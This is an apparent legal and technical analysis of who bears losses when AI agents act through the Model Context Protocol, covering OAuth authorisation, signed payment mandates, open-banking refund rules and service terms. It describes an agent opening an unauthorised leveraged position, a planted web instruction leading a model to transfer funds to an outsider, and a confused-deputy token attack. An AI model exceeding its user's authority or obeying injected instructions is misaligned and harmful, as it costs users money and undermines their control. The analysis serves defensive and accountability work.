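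Syed submitted the document in June 2026 as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. No IETF group had adopted it by then, so it has less authority than its place on the IETF website may suggest. It was due to expire on 3 December. One of its proposed rules forbids servers to process tool calls before the opening handshake, a step that the July revision abolished.

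MCP has binding security requirements, but the main ones for tools are so general that developers have to work out for themselves how to meet them. One requirement is to "validate all tool inputs", but it doesn't explain how. Syed describes a known flaw in servers that fetch web addresses: an attacker supplies an address that leads into the operator's private network, and the server fetches it. People have reported this flaw in a server from the MCP project's own code collection. Syed would require servers to check where an address actually leads at the moment they connect, which is far more specific than the protocol's requirement.

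### From a broken MUST to a negligence claim

A MUST determines whether a program conforms to the standard. If the currency server skips its input checks, it no longer conforms, but the specification sets no penalty for this. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm someone, and courts and legislatures decide who owes it. A server that omits the required `resultType` field from a reply breaks a MUST but endangers nobody, because a client may treat the reply as complete. A court might well find a host careless for letting a model open leveraged positions without asking the user, even though this breaks no MUST.

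A breach of the protocol could still be evidence of negligence. Common-law courts often consider an industry's published standards when deciding what a careful company would have done, although they don't treat them as conclusive. For example, the protocol requires a server to reject a request whose headers and body don't match. If a server accepts such a request and makes a transfer that an employer's gateway was set to block, the employer can show which requirement the server broke and how that led to the loss.

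A breach of the duty to implement "proper access controls" would be harder to prove, because experts could disagree about what is proper. But that duty has been in the specification since 2024, so an operator could hardly argue that nobody had thought of the danger.

Recommendations might be useful to a claimant too. A company needs a good reason to depart from a SHOULD, and users' annoyance at the prompts seems a weak one when the order was for $10,000. A judge also doesn't have to follow the convention about capital letters. Even in lower case, the consent principles are evidence that the protocol's designers foresaw what could happen if a host didn't ask for consent.

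The companies can also use the specification to defend themselves, as the host company could with the rule on re-issuing broken requests. In the wrong-order case, the server operator can show that it checked the inputs and that they were valid.

Even with a clear breach, the user would still have to show that the company owed a duty of care, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law allows a claim for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from injury or damage to property. In the false-description case, the user wouldn't need to prove carelessness, because the operator took the $800 on purpose.

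### The disclaimers

The project addresses liability only in its licence. Anthropic first published the specification under the MIT licence, and the project has been moving new contributions to the Apache License 2.0. Both are standard open-source licences that provide the material without warranty and exclude the authors' liability for damage arising from its use. The Apache licence makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

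These clauses protect the people who wrote the specification. If a host company had to refund a repeated order and blamed the maintainers for the rule on re-issuing requests, the maintainers could rely on the licence. They might not be able to rely on it against the user, who has probably never seen the specification or agreed to anything about it. The licence doesn't protect the host company or the server operator against their own customers, so they need their own terms for that.

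Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) also offers the MCP Registry, the project's public directory of servers, "as is". It disclaims responsibility for the listed servers and advises people to evaluate each one before using it. Developers who list a server agree not to submit data meant to mislead others. An operator who listed the dishonest currency tool with its false description would break that promise, but the terms don't offer the user any compensation for the breach.

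## Why an interface standard leaves liability open

MCP has no rules about losses, which may be an oversight or the right choice for a standard of this kind. Four arguments support the second view. They concern scope (many kinds of tools share one message format), consent (nobody owes money without a binding commitment), jurisdiction (national laws differ), and adoption (developers must be willing to use the standard). Researchers who design payment systems for AI agents have published the main premises of the scope and consent arguments, though for other purposes. The jurisdiction and adoption arguments are reconstructions based on how lawyers and standards bodies have handled similar problems.

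### Scope: one format for forecasts and bank transfers

A `tools/call` request has the same structure whether the tool looks up tomorrow's weather or transfers $10,000, but the cost of a failure depends on the tool. A wrong forecast usually costs nothing, while a deleted database costs whatever it takes to rebuild it. No single rule on losses could serve every call, because a rule has to define failure, put a figure on the harm and specify who pays, and the sensible answers differ from tool to tool.

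If server operators had to cover every loss, someone who runs a free weather tool could owe a farmer the value of a ruined harvest. If operators only had to refund their fees, the weather tool's operator would owe nothing, but a user who lost $10,000 in the wrong-order case would get back very little, or nothing if the tool was free.

Hua and colleagues include no universal model for measuring losses or pricing risk in their proposed payment standard, because these depend on the field, the asset the user hands over and the form the harm takes. This reasoning gives limited support to a standard that leaves losses out, since their own standard does deal with losses.

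Their design also points to the main weakness of the scope argument, which is that a common format doesn't require common content. MCP already lets each operator write a different input schema for each tool. It could let operators declare loss terms in the same way, with a maximum amount (which the weather tool's operator could set to zero), a deadline for claims and the name of the company that pays.

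Tools vary too much for one rule about losses to fit them all, but MCP could still give each operator a standard place to state its own terms. A defender of MCP's silence can object that these terms would be no more trustworthy than a "refunds guaranteed" label. That objection is about unreliable promises rather than the variety of tools.

### Consent: a specification binds nobody to pay

A company can owe a user money under a contract, a statute, the refund rules of a scheme it has joined, or a general legal duty it has breached, such as the duty of care. Publishing a specification creates none of these obligations for the companies that later build on it. Even if the next version of MCP required hosts to compensate users for repeated orders, the user would still need a separate legal ground for claiming the $199.

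Hua and colleagues build on the same premise. Every job under their standard starts with a signed agreement that sets out the task, the payment, the test for success and the deadlines for claims. They write that this agreement "binds the parties". The parties take on the obligation by signing the agreement, for which the standard supplies the form.

Voluntary rules become binding, however, when a party with enough bargaining power insists on them. A bank that wants to issue cards has to accept the card network's rules. A large host company could likewise refuse to connect to any server whose operator hadn't accepted rules on who bears losses. If MCP contained such rules, thousands of companies could adopt the same wording just by naming the standard in their contracts.

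The reply is that the wording on losses would work equally well in a separate document, which companies could accept or reject without affecting whether their programs can exchange messages. This is a convincing reason to put the rules in a separate document, but somebody still has to write that document and get companies to sign it.

### Jurisdiction: national law would override a global rule

People use MCP in many countries, and each country has some mandatory law, meaning rules that a contract can't exclude. These rules differ, particularly for consumers and payments, and courts apply them over any private rule that conflicts. A single worldwide rule on who bears losses would therefore be unenforceable in some countries and could mislead users there about their rights.

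Lawyers who drafted contracts for earlier computer messages worked within such limits. The American Bar Association's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement*, published in 1990, covers only sales of goods within the United States. According to its commentary, the parties may vary most of the relevant commercial law by agreement, but not the general obligations of good faith, diligence, reasonableness and care. The commentary advises lawyers to write their own provisions for international trade.

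Yet private rules on losses work across borders. The International Chamber of Commerce publishes a set of trade terms, the Incoterms, which determine when the risk of loss or damage to goods passes from seller to buyer. Traders worldwide write them into their contracts. A global rule can also leave room for local law by setting only a minimum, as the certificate industry's rule on liability caps does.

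Incoterms mostly govern deals between businesses, though, and most legal systems give businesses wide freedom to bargain. The user in the currency example is a consumer. A minimum that depends on local law would also not help users in countries whose law gives them no claim. These differences don't rule out a global rule, but they are a good reason to keep it modest.

### Adoption: a costly standard might go unused

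Nobody has to use MCP. A rule in the standard about who bears losses would make each server more expensive to run, and the burden would fall hardest on volunteers and small firms that give their tools away. Some of them would keep their custom connectors or choose a rival standard, and MCP would lose the wide support that makes it useful. People who lost money might also sue the organisation behind the rule.

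The closest evidence comes from website certificates, which help a browser check that it has reached the right site. In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, was drafting its first baseline requirements for issuers. Schultze (2011) complained on a Mozilla discussion list that the drafters had left liability issues for future revisions. He accepted that liability was a difficult topic but thought comprehensive requirements had to cover it.

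The drafters postponed the question of liability so that the rest could go ahead, which fits the adoption argument. But the episode doesn't show that any issuer would have refused to accept a liability rule. The same Forum restricts liability caps for a more thoroughly checked type of certificate, and issuers still sell those certificates.

Certificate issuers are established companies with paying customers, whereas a hobbyist can publish an MCP server. This difference is a strong argument against including a rule on liability for losses in the core protocol. It is a much weaker argument against an optional extension for servers that move money, because a hobbyist's weather tool, for example, would never need to support it.

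Leaving a subject out of a standard doesn't always protect the organisation that wrote it from lawsuits. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the association owed a duty of care to a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion. The association had failed to recommend a screening test that might have kept the infected blood out of the supply. The patient's injury was physical, however, and courts are much more reluctant to impose such a duty for purely financial losses.

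### Electronic data interchange: a contract beside the format

In electronic data interchange (EDI), companies send each other purchase orders, invoices and similar documents as structured computer messages. The technical standards define what each message contains. Trading partners deal with legal issues in a separate contract, for which the American Bar Association has published a model.

The two companies first list the message types and technical standards they will use in an appendix. Choosing a standard makes its technical requirements part of the contract. A message of an unlisted type has no effect between them unless the recipient justifiably relied on it. The companies can negotiate terms such as warranties and liability for defective goods, or rely on their printed forms or the general law. The commentary warns lawyers not to treat the appendix as merely technical.

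One optional clause allocates losses caused by a network provider, a company that carries or stores the messages. Each trading partner is liable to the other for its own provider's mistakes. If both use the same provider, the partner that sent the message is liable for how the provider handles it. Without the clause, neither partner is liable to the other under the contract for a provider's conduct, unless that conduct causes one of them to breach another term.

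The clause assigns liability precisely in the repeated-order case. Suppose the host company and the broker had signed such an agreement, adapted to currency orders, and both used the server operator as their provider. If the operator's system lost the broker's confirmation, the broker would be liable to the host company, because the confirmation was the broker's message. If the system had garbled the order on its way to the broker, the host company would be liable instead. In either case, liability would still be subject to the contract's exclusion of certain damages, and a provision on events beyond a party's control might also excuse the loss.

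None of this would give the user a right to the $199. The agreement is for commercial trading partners, and its drafters state that they did not intend it for consumer transactions. The agreement also leaves open what either company could claim from the provider, since that depends on the provider's service contract.

Other bodies have also offered users a contract without putting contract terms into the messages. The *European Model EDI Agreement*, which the European Commission recommended in 1994, has separate articles on technical specifications, liability, disputes and applicable law. The *Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement* (1998) from NAESB, a standards body for the US energy industry, is a blank contract for companies that exchange data "in agreed formats".

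Companies that use electronic data interchange (EDI) usually know each other before they send the first message, so they can sign a trading partner agreement. MCP is useful largely because it removes that step. A similar agreement for MCP would have to work more like a membership scheme, in which each company accepts the terms once and is then bound to every other member.

### Open banking: who pays first, and who pays in the end

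Open banking is a closer match for the currency example. It lets customers give an outside company access to their bank account through the bank's API, to read data or start payments. As with MCP, the outside company and the bank may never have dealt with each other.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, settles who pays when an outside company starts a payment that the customer didn't authorise. The bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. If the outside company was responsible, it must then compensate the bank. The outside company must also prove that the payment was properly authenticated and that its part of the process had no technical fault.

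The customer therefore doesn't have to work out whose software failed. The bank has a realistic chance of recovering its money because the directive requires payment initiators to be licensed and to carry professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee, though it doesn't require them to have a contract with the bank. Industry groups such as the Berlin Group wrote the technical standards for the APIs, but the duty to refund comes from the legislation.

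If the currency server were a licensed payment initiator and the user's money was held in an EU payment account, these rules would work well in the false-description case. The user would report the $800 transfer, and the account provider would refund it and seek repayment from the operator. In the wrong-order case, the companies could argue that the user had authorised the assistant to act, and a refund rule for unauthorised payments doesn't settle that argument.

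In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring many banks to share customers' data, including the details needed to start a payment, with companies the customers choose. US payment law already gave consumers some refund rights against their banks, but banks and technology companies disagreed about who should bear the cost of those refunds.

The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) reports wide disagreement about liability among those who commented on the proposal. Many banks and other data holders expected customers to come to them for refunds, and feared that the outside companies would lack the money to pay them back. They criticised the regulator for assuming that private contracts and existing statutes could allocate these losses, and generally wanted comprehensive liability rules or legal protection for themselves. A trade association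 for the outside companies and a data aggregator, which collects account data for other companies, considered the existing statutes and the proposed security duties adequate, but they too had doubts about relying on individual contracts with banks.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2024) asked the regulator not to require banks to share payment details or, failing that, to place appropriate liability obligations on the companies that received the details. The banks did not get the liability regime they asked for, and several banking organisations challenged the rule in court.

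The rule has been on hold since 29 October 2025, when a federal court stayed its compliance dates, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) explains that the court also barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsiders it, so the first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The CFPB then sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review. The proposal was still not public when Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reported the submission in August.

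The proposal looks unlikely to bring a quick settlement. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on how the new rule treats fees for access to data. Americans continue to share their account data in the meantime, so open banking can evidently operate while companies still argue over losses, as long as other law or individual contracts cover at least some of those losses.

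### Website certificates: a limit on liability caps

The certificate industry shows that a voluntary body can write a liability rule. The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* cover certificates whose issuer checks the legal identity of the organisation behind a website. Membership of the Forum is voluntary, but issuers can't easily ignore its rules because browser makers decide which issuers their browsers trust.

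The clause in the CA/Browser Forum's *Pre-Ballot 209 EV Liability*, a 2017 proposal to amend the guidelines, lets certificate issuers limit their liability, but to no less than $2,000 per person per certificate. It covers only "legally recognized and provable claims" by subscribers, who obtain certificates for their websites, and relying parties, such as visitors who trusted a certificate.

Under the rule, an issuer's terms can't cap its liability below $2,000, but a visitor must still prove a claim that the relevant law recognises. If a visitor proves a claim for $800 lost to a fraudulent site, the issuer can't use its terms to reduce it to, say, $50. A visitor with a valid claim for $10,000 could still end up with only $2,000.

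The 2017 proposal would also have allowed caps of $100,000 for all claims over one certificate and $5 million for all certificates issued in a twelve-month period. If 200 visitors each had a valid $2,000 claim over the same certificate, they would be owed $400,000 in total. Under the $100,000 cap, each would receive $500 if they shared the money equally. A cap on total claims can therefore reduce what each person receives below the per-person minimum.

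An earlier proposal to the CA/Browser Forum (2014) recommended insurance of $100,000 per claim for issuers of these certificates and an "easy access" claims process. Its proposers evidently thought customers needed more than a limit on what issuers could put in their terms.

In MCP, host companies could take the role of the browser makers. A host that runs a directory of approved servers could require every operator that handles money to accept a minimum level of liability. The protocol would not need to change, but the host company would have to be willing to turn operators away.

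### Payment as a separate layer

A broader argument for leaving liability out of MCP is based on how engineers divide complex systems into layers, each with its own job. The software that carries data across the internet works the same way whether the data contains a payment or a holiday photograph. On this view, MCP should carry tool calls, while payments, refunds and compensation belong in a layer above it. Hua and colleagues follow this division by placing their proposal in what they call the settlement layer.

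Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, also put payment and incentives in "a different architectural layer", but only in one bullet point, which labels that layer "economic coordination" and gives no further argument. Their paper is about how groups of AI agents could make decisions together, through functions such as membership, debate and voting. The bullet explains why payment falls outside that subject. It doesn't address whether a standard for tool calls should deal with losses, so it provides only weak support for leaving them out of MCP.

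Their method is more useful here. They judge each protocol by what its specification defines, not by what developers could build on top of it. For example, a protocol may carry a vote between agents without being able to check or enforce it. By the same test, a refund link in MCP's `_meta` field doesn't count as a liability rule.

Kang and Diponegoro also distinguish gaps that an extension could fill from gaps that need a new layer. Applied to liability, this means an extension could supply a standard format for loss terms, but not a company that is legally bound and financially able to pay.

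Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, support the division into layers but call MCP "a necessary interoperability layer" and not a complete solution for governance. They argue that today's protocols do not fully provide the economic and governance functions that trustworthy agents would need. For instance, the protocols have no built-in way to undo the changes made by a job that stops halfway.

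That criticism shows the limits of the layering argument. A separate layer, such as a contract or payment scheme, can decide who bears the $199 in the repeated-order case, but somebody must first establish that request 8 repeated request 7. The layer depends on the messages below it for much of the evidence, and those messages don't show the repetition.

### What stood beside the message formats

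Message formats don't normally cover liability, which is dealt with in separate documents. Contracts set the loss rules for EDI, legislation sets them for open banking in Europe, and guidelines for issuers set a minimum liability in the certificate industry. How much each arrangement would help a user depends on the terms of those documents. The table applies versions of the three arrangements to the false-description case, in which the operator took $800.

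| Arrangement | Who would owe the user the $800 | What the user would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trading partner agreement between the host company and the broker | Nobody under the agreement, because the user is not a party | Find a claim under another contract or general law |
| A refund rule like the EU's | The broker, which could then recover the money from the operator | Report the unauthorised transfer |
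| A liability floor like the one for certificates | The operator, whose terms could not cap the claim below $2,000 | Prove the claim and collect from the operator |

Only the EU's approach gives the user an easily found party who must pay promptly. It required a statutory duty to refund, a regulator to license the outside companies, and insurance or a similar guarantee to back the bank's claim against them. The trading partner agreement leaves consumers out, and the liability floor is worth little if the operator has disappeared.

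Like many other interface standards, MCP leaves liability out of its messages, but it differs in that it can connect a user's money to a stranger's server before anyone has accepted a duty to refund losses or shown that they could afford to.

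## Permission to act and proof of what happened

When the user in the currency example first connected the server, a login page listed the requested access and the user clicked "Allow". That click gave the assistant technical permission, a credential that makes the server accept its calls. Authority is what the user agreed the assistant could do, such as convert $10,000 and take no other risk. Proof is the set of records that could show a judge or a card network what the user permitted, what the user agreed to and what then happened.

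Permission, authority and a record can each exist without the others. In the wrong-order case, the assistant has permission but no authority. If its credential expires before it can place the order the user asked for, it has authority but no permission. It may also have both without anyone keeping a record. *Agent Principal Binding* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, warns that merging separate claims into one token or audit record can imply more authority or accountability than the recipient can verify.

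None of the three is a rule about who pays. A refund may depend on whether the user authorised the payment, as it does under EU law, but the duty to refund comes from the law itself. *PACT* (2026), another individual draft, requires an agent's contract to include a co-signed term allocating liability, and leaves authorisation and audit to other standards.

### How MCP grants access

MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the user is the resource owner, the client requests access on the user's behalf, and the MCP server is the resource server, which accepts or refuses requests. An authorisation server logs the user in and issues access tokens. The MCP server's operator can run its own authorisation server or use another company's.

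The process has seven steps:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and gives the address of a document about itself. It should also name the scopes, or kinds of access, that the request needs.
2. The client reads the document to find the authorisation server, and notes that server's identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server with a client ID.
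4. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. Its request names the scopes and the MCP server it wants to use.
5. The user logs in and approves, and the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
6. The client exchanges the code for a token. It also has to present a secret that it prepared before step 4, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
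7. The client attaches the token to every request, and the server checks it each time.

The operator chooses the scopes. The currency server might use `orders:write` for conversions and leveraged positions, and `transfers:write` for transfers. If a token lacks a required scope, the server should list what is missing, and the client can ask the user to approve it. Because a server may determine the required scopes from a call's inputs, the operator could require a separate scope for leverage. The user would then be asked to approve that scope before the first leveraged trade, but probably not again before the second.

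Authorisation is optional in MCP, though the specification recommends it for remote servers. A server on the user's own computer should instead take its credentials from that computer's settings, so there may be no approval page and no outside record of what the user agreed to. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that bugs in legitimate local servers could cause irrecoverable data loss. If such a server deletes the user's files, installing it may have been the only permission the user gave.

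### Why the client's token stops at the server

A token for the currency server should work only there. The client must name the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. The server must not pass the client's token on to the broker. It needs a separate token for the broker's API, based on the user's permission to place orders and make transfers. Each conversion therefore requires two permissions, one for the assistant to use the server and another for the operator to use the brokerage account.

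Passing tokens through would let clients get around checks that depend on who holds the token, such as request limits. The broker's logs might also show the server's requests as coming from somebody else, which would make an investigation harder. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already described the ban in its June 2025 version.

Even with separate tokens, an outsider can sometimes obtain permission that the user never gave. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack. It can happen when the operator uses a single client ID with the broker for every assistant. After the user first approves access, the broker's login page stores a cookie so that the user doesn't have to approve it again. An attacker then registers a program with the currency server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the broker recognises the cookie and skips the approval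 page, and the attacker gets a valid token for the currency server. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires such operators to obtain the user's consent separately for each client.

### What changed in 2026

The July revision tightened the login process. Before a client exchanges a code for a token, it must compare any issuer named in the response with the one it recorded earlier. This makes it harder for a dishonest authorisation server to obtain a code that another server issued. Authorisation servers should name themselves in the response, but they don't have to yet.

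The revision also discourages automatic registration, in which a client asks each authorisation server for a new ID. Clients should instead use a web address as their ID and publish a description of themselves there. An address on the host company's website is better evidence of which assistant asked for access than the unverified name in a tool call.

Employers can also use an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It lets an IT department use the company's existing login system to decide which agents may reach which systems. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe) credits it to MCP's latest release, but *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) dates it to 18 June, about six weeks earlier. Extensions have their own version numbers, so this one could be introduced without the July release. Employers can use it to cut off an agent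 quickly, but it doesn't check whether an order is good or bad.

### A valid token with an unwanted order

In the wrong-order case, every check succeeds. The token is genuine and unexpired, it was issued for the currency server, and it includes `orders:write`. The operator's token for the broker is also valid, so the leveraged order goes through.

The user's actual instruction, a plain conversion of $10,000 by the end of the day, is in the conversation with the assistant. The user may have approved the token weeks before giving that instruction. A separate scope for leverage might have stopped this order, but scopes describe kinds of action, and the user authorized only one conversion of one amount. A token that permits that conversion would usually permit a second one too.

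The valid token therefore proves little about what the user wanted. General law determines whether the order still counts as the user's own.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records an agent's authority to make individual purchases. Work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. AP2's central document is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do. The signature lets a recipient check which key signed the statement and whether anyone has changed it since.

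AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides each purchase between two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it, including the credential provider (a digital wallet, for example) and the merchant's payment processor. Both contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the merchant-signed checkout, so an attacker who stole a Payment Mandate couldn't use it for a different purchase.

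If the user is present, they review and approve the final purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model. If the user will be absent, they approve an open mandate, which sets limits. The agent later uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for a specific purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check that mandate against the limits.

AP2 is designed for shopping, so the currency example needs some adapting. With the broker as the merchant, an open Payment Mandate might include these limits:

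```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 1000000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "broker_1", "name": "Example Broker" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The maximum is in cents, so it equals $10,000. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the field as a whole number of cents but gives "100.50" as an example. A broker that followed the example would read this limit in dollars, as $1 million.

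These limits wouldn't stop the wrong order, because its stake is also $10,000 and goes to the same broker. The Checkout Mandate could stop it by listing ordinary Canadian dollars as the only acceptable item. The broker would then have to reject a leveraged position, which has a different item code. AP2 has no ready-made limit on leverage or the exchange rate. Companies can define new limits, and a recipient that doesn't recognise one must treat the check as failed.

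The planted-instruction case is closer to what AP2's designers had in mind. They assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every model as a potential attacker. If the broker required a mandate for transfers too, the list of allowed payees would block the $10,000 transfer to the outsider, even if the word "settlement" led the model to attempt it.

AP2 also addresses the repeated order. The recipient of a mandate must return a signed receipt that reports success or failure. Unless the user has allowed repeat purchases, the agent must not try again under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. In the example, the reply never arrives, so the agent has no such receipt and must not place the second order. Payment companies may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

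### Verifiable Intent's layers

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and released it in March 2026. It is compatible with AP2 and likewise gives merchants and payment companies signed evidence of what the user approved. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), still a draft in April, describes up to three layers of credentials:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Lifetime |
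| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, part of the card number and the key on the user's device | About a year |
| 2, user present | The user's device | The final purchase and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | The user's device | Limits on the purchase and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent only | The agent | The final purchase and payment | About 5 minutes |

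Each layer identifies the key that must sign the next, so a recipient can trace the agent's purchase back to the user. The agent splits the third layer, sending the payment details to the card network and the purchase details to the merchant. Matching identifiers connect the two parts.

The draft gives the example of a user who asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software can enforce the shop and the price, but brand, colour and size are only descriptive, so a racket of the wrong size could pass every check. In the currency example, a leveraged trade could pass in the same way if the words "no leverage" appeared only in a description.

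Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the parties to a dispute can rely on "a clear audit trail to resolve it quickly and fairly". The draft and AP2 both exclude dispute resolution from their scope. They supply evidence, but the card network or a court still has to decide the outcome.

### Which disputes do signatures settle?

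| Question in dispute | Would the signed records answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Has anyone altered the mandate since it was signed? | Yes |
| Did the agent stay within the user's limits? | Yes, for limits that software can check |
| Did the user approve this exact purchase? | Yes, if the user was present and the approval screen worked properly |
| Did the user understand the purchase? | No |
| Was it what the user wanted, within the limits? | Often not |
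| Did the merchant deliver what it promised? | No, a receipt shows only what the merchant reported |
| Who must refund the user? | No |

The third answer also depends on who signed. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In the first, the user signs with a credential from an outside issuer, which vouches that the approval screen presented the request properly. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, and merchants trust that it asked the user. If the user later denies approving anything under the second arrangement, the main evidence against them may be the signature of a company with its own interest in the dispute.

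Signed limits can also hurt a user who set them too loosely. If the user approved any currency product up to $10,000, the companies can prove that the leveraged position was within the mandate. *ADRP* (2026), an individual draft that proposes a system for resolving disputes between agents, argues that once there is proof of what an agent did, disagreements shift to what the instructions meant. It reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, are about ambiguous specifications rather than whether something happened. This argument helps justify the draft's own proposal, which is a reason for caution, but the tennis example supports it.

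A user may have trouble obtaining the signed records. AP2 lists the shopping agent, the merchant and the payment companies as parties that may be able to supply them in a dispute, but not the user. AP2 also doesn't cover how the records are kept or retrieved. In Verifiable Intent, according to the FIDO Alliance, each party receives only the details it needs, and no single participant sees the full record. This protects the user's privacy, but someone has to collect the pieces before they can be used as evidence.

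### The records a claimant would need

Most tool calls have no signed mandate, so a claimant would have to rely on ordinary business records:

| Record | What it could show | Who probably holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's prompt and everything else the model read | What the user asked for, and whether an outsider's text intervened | The host company, perhaps also the model developer |
| The tool descriptions as the model received them | Whether a description misled the model | The host company and the server operator |
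| The inputs of the call | What the model ordered | The host company and the server operator |
| The user's approval | Whether anyone saw the order before it went out | The host company |
| The result | What the server reported, and what happened to the money | The host company and the server operator for the report, the broker for the trade |
| The times | The sequence of events | Each company, by its own clock |

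The user can probably see only the chat history and the broker's statements. The user can't rely on the current tool description to match the old one, since an operator can change it at any time. A call or reply can also be valid without including the time.

MCP doesn't require anyone to keep these records. It recommends that clients log tool use, but it doesn't specify what a log must contain, how long a company must keep it or whether the user may see it.

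The protocol also has a logging feature that lets a server send the client messages about its work. Under the July version of the protocol, a server may send these messages only when the client asks for them in its request, and even then it doesn't have to. The same version deprecates the feature without a replacement, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python kit. Claimants lose little, because servers never had to send the messages and clients didn't have to store them.

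Duraphe, a software engineer writing in September 2026 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks whether an organisation could find out what an agent did and who authorised it. According to the article's summary, MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. This is right about logging, at least for records that could serve as evidence, but overstated about tracing. The July version standardises the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement, so companies can match their records of the same task. The Python kit also traces every message by default.

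A trace can show that a call took place, how long it took and whether it failed. It doesn't have to contain the user's prompt, and a client can send a valid request without a trace identifier, as in the earlier example. Trace identifiers have become more useful because the July revision removed the session IDs that operators could have used to group calls in their logs.

Duraphe writes about businesses, which can at least search their own systems. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP permissions may span several systems and organisations. The user in the currency example would have to ask at least three companies for records, and each might later be a defendant.

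### Would the records identify the cause?

In the wrong-order case, the host company's log would probably show a request for a plain conversion followed by a call to `open_position`. The server's and broker's records would show only a valid order, so they couldn't reveal the mistake by themselves. Even the host company's log wouldn't settle whether the model developer or the host company was at fault, because the host company writes some of the instructions the model receives. If nobody kept the tool descriptions, the host company could also claim that the server operator's wording had misled the model.

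The false-description case depends on the broker's records, because the host company's log would contain only the server's false figures. The ban on passing tokens through means the operator has to use its own token with the broker, so the broker's log should show the operator as the source of the $800 transfer. If the operator had been able to reuse the client's token, the log might have shown the host company as the source.

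The planted-instruction case is the easiest to misread. If the host company logged only the call to `transfer_funds`, the loss would look like a wrong order. To identify the planted instruction, an investigator would need a copy of the web page as the model read it, including the hidden text, because the outsider may have changed the page since. Even with that copy, the investigator could show that the instruction came before the transfer and matched it, but could not be certain that it caused the model's decision.

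The host company might also deny that its software sent the call. *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), an individual draft, describes a similar dispute in which an agent's operator blames a later filter for a harmful output. It proposes that every agent sign hashes of what it received and what it produced. MCP's access tokens don't provide this evidence, because anyone holding a token can use it and it contains no signature of the call's contents.

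In the repeated-order case, no single company's records are enough to establish what happened. The server's log would show two identical requests, but not whether the user wanted both. The client's log should show that the client stopped waiting for the first reply, but the Model Context Protocol assigns no standard error code to a client-side timeout, so each developer may record it differently. A shared trace identifier would help connect the two requests.

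## How contract terms divide the loss

Even if the records prove what happened to the $10,000, the user still has to find a company that promised to cover the loss. The first place to look is the terms the user accepted when signing up. In the currency example, the user has one contract with the host company, another with the broker and perhaps a third with the server operator. The companies also have contracts with each other, which can shift the loss between them without giving the user a claim.

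### The user and the host company

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning things Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating other software. The user also acknowledges that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and agrees not to rely on them without checking. The wrong-order case fits that description, and the terms leave the loss with the user.

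Anthropic provides the service "as is" and disclaims all warranties, including any promise that the service is accurate, reliable or fit for a particular purpose. Users connect third-party services at their own risk, so between Anthropic and the user, the terms also put the $800 loss in the false-description case on the user.

The terms also require the user to indemnify Anthropic for claims and legal costs arising from the user's use of the service or its Actions. If the broker sued Anthropic over the leveraged order, Anthropic could ask the user, who had already lost $10,000, to pay its legal costs.

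OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, similarly make users solely responsible for the actions they take through third-party apps, which OpenAI does not verify. The terms state in capitals that users should not enable an app unless they trust it and have read the app's own terms. Users of ChatGPT's agentic features are also responsible for transactions made on their behalf, and must supervise the agent as closely as the task's possible consequences require. If something goes wrong, they must promptly contact their bank or payment provider. This may be the most useful instruction in either document, because a payment provider may have refund rules that the host company's contract lacks.

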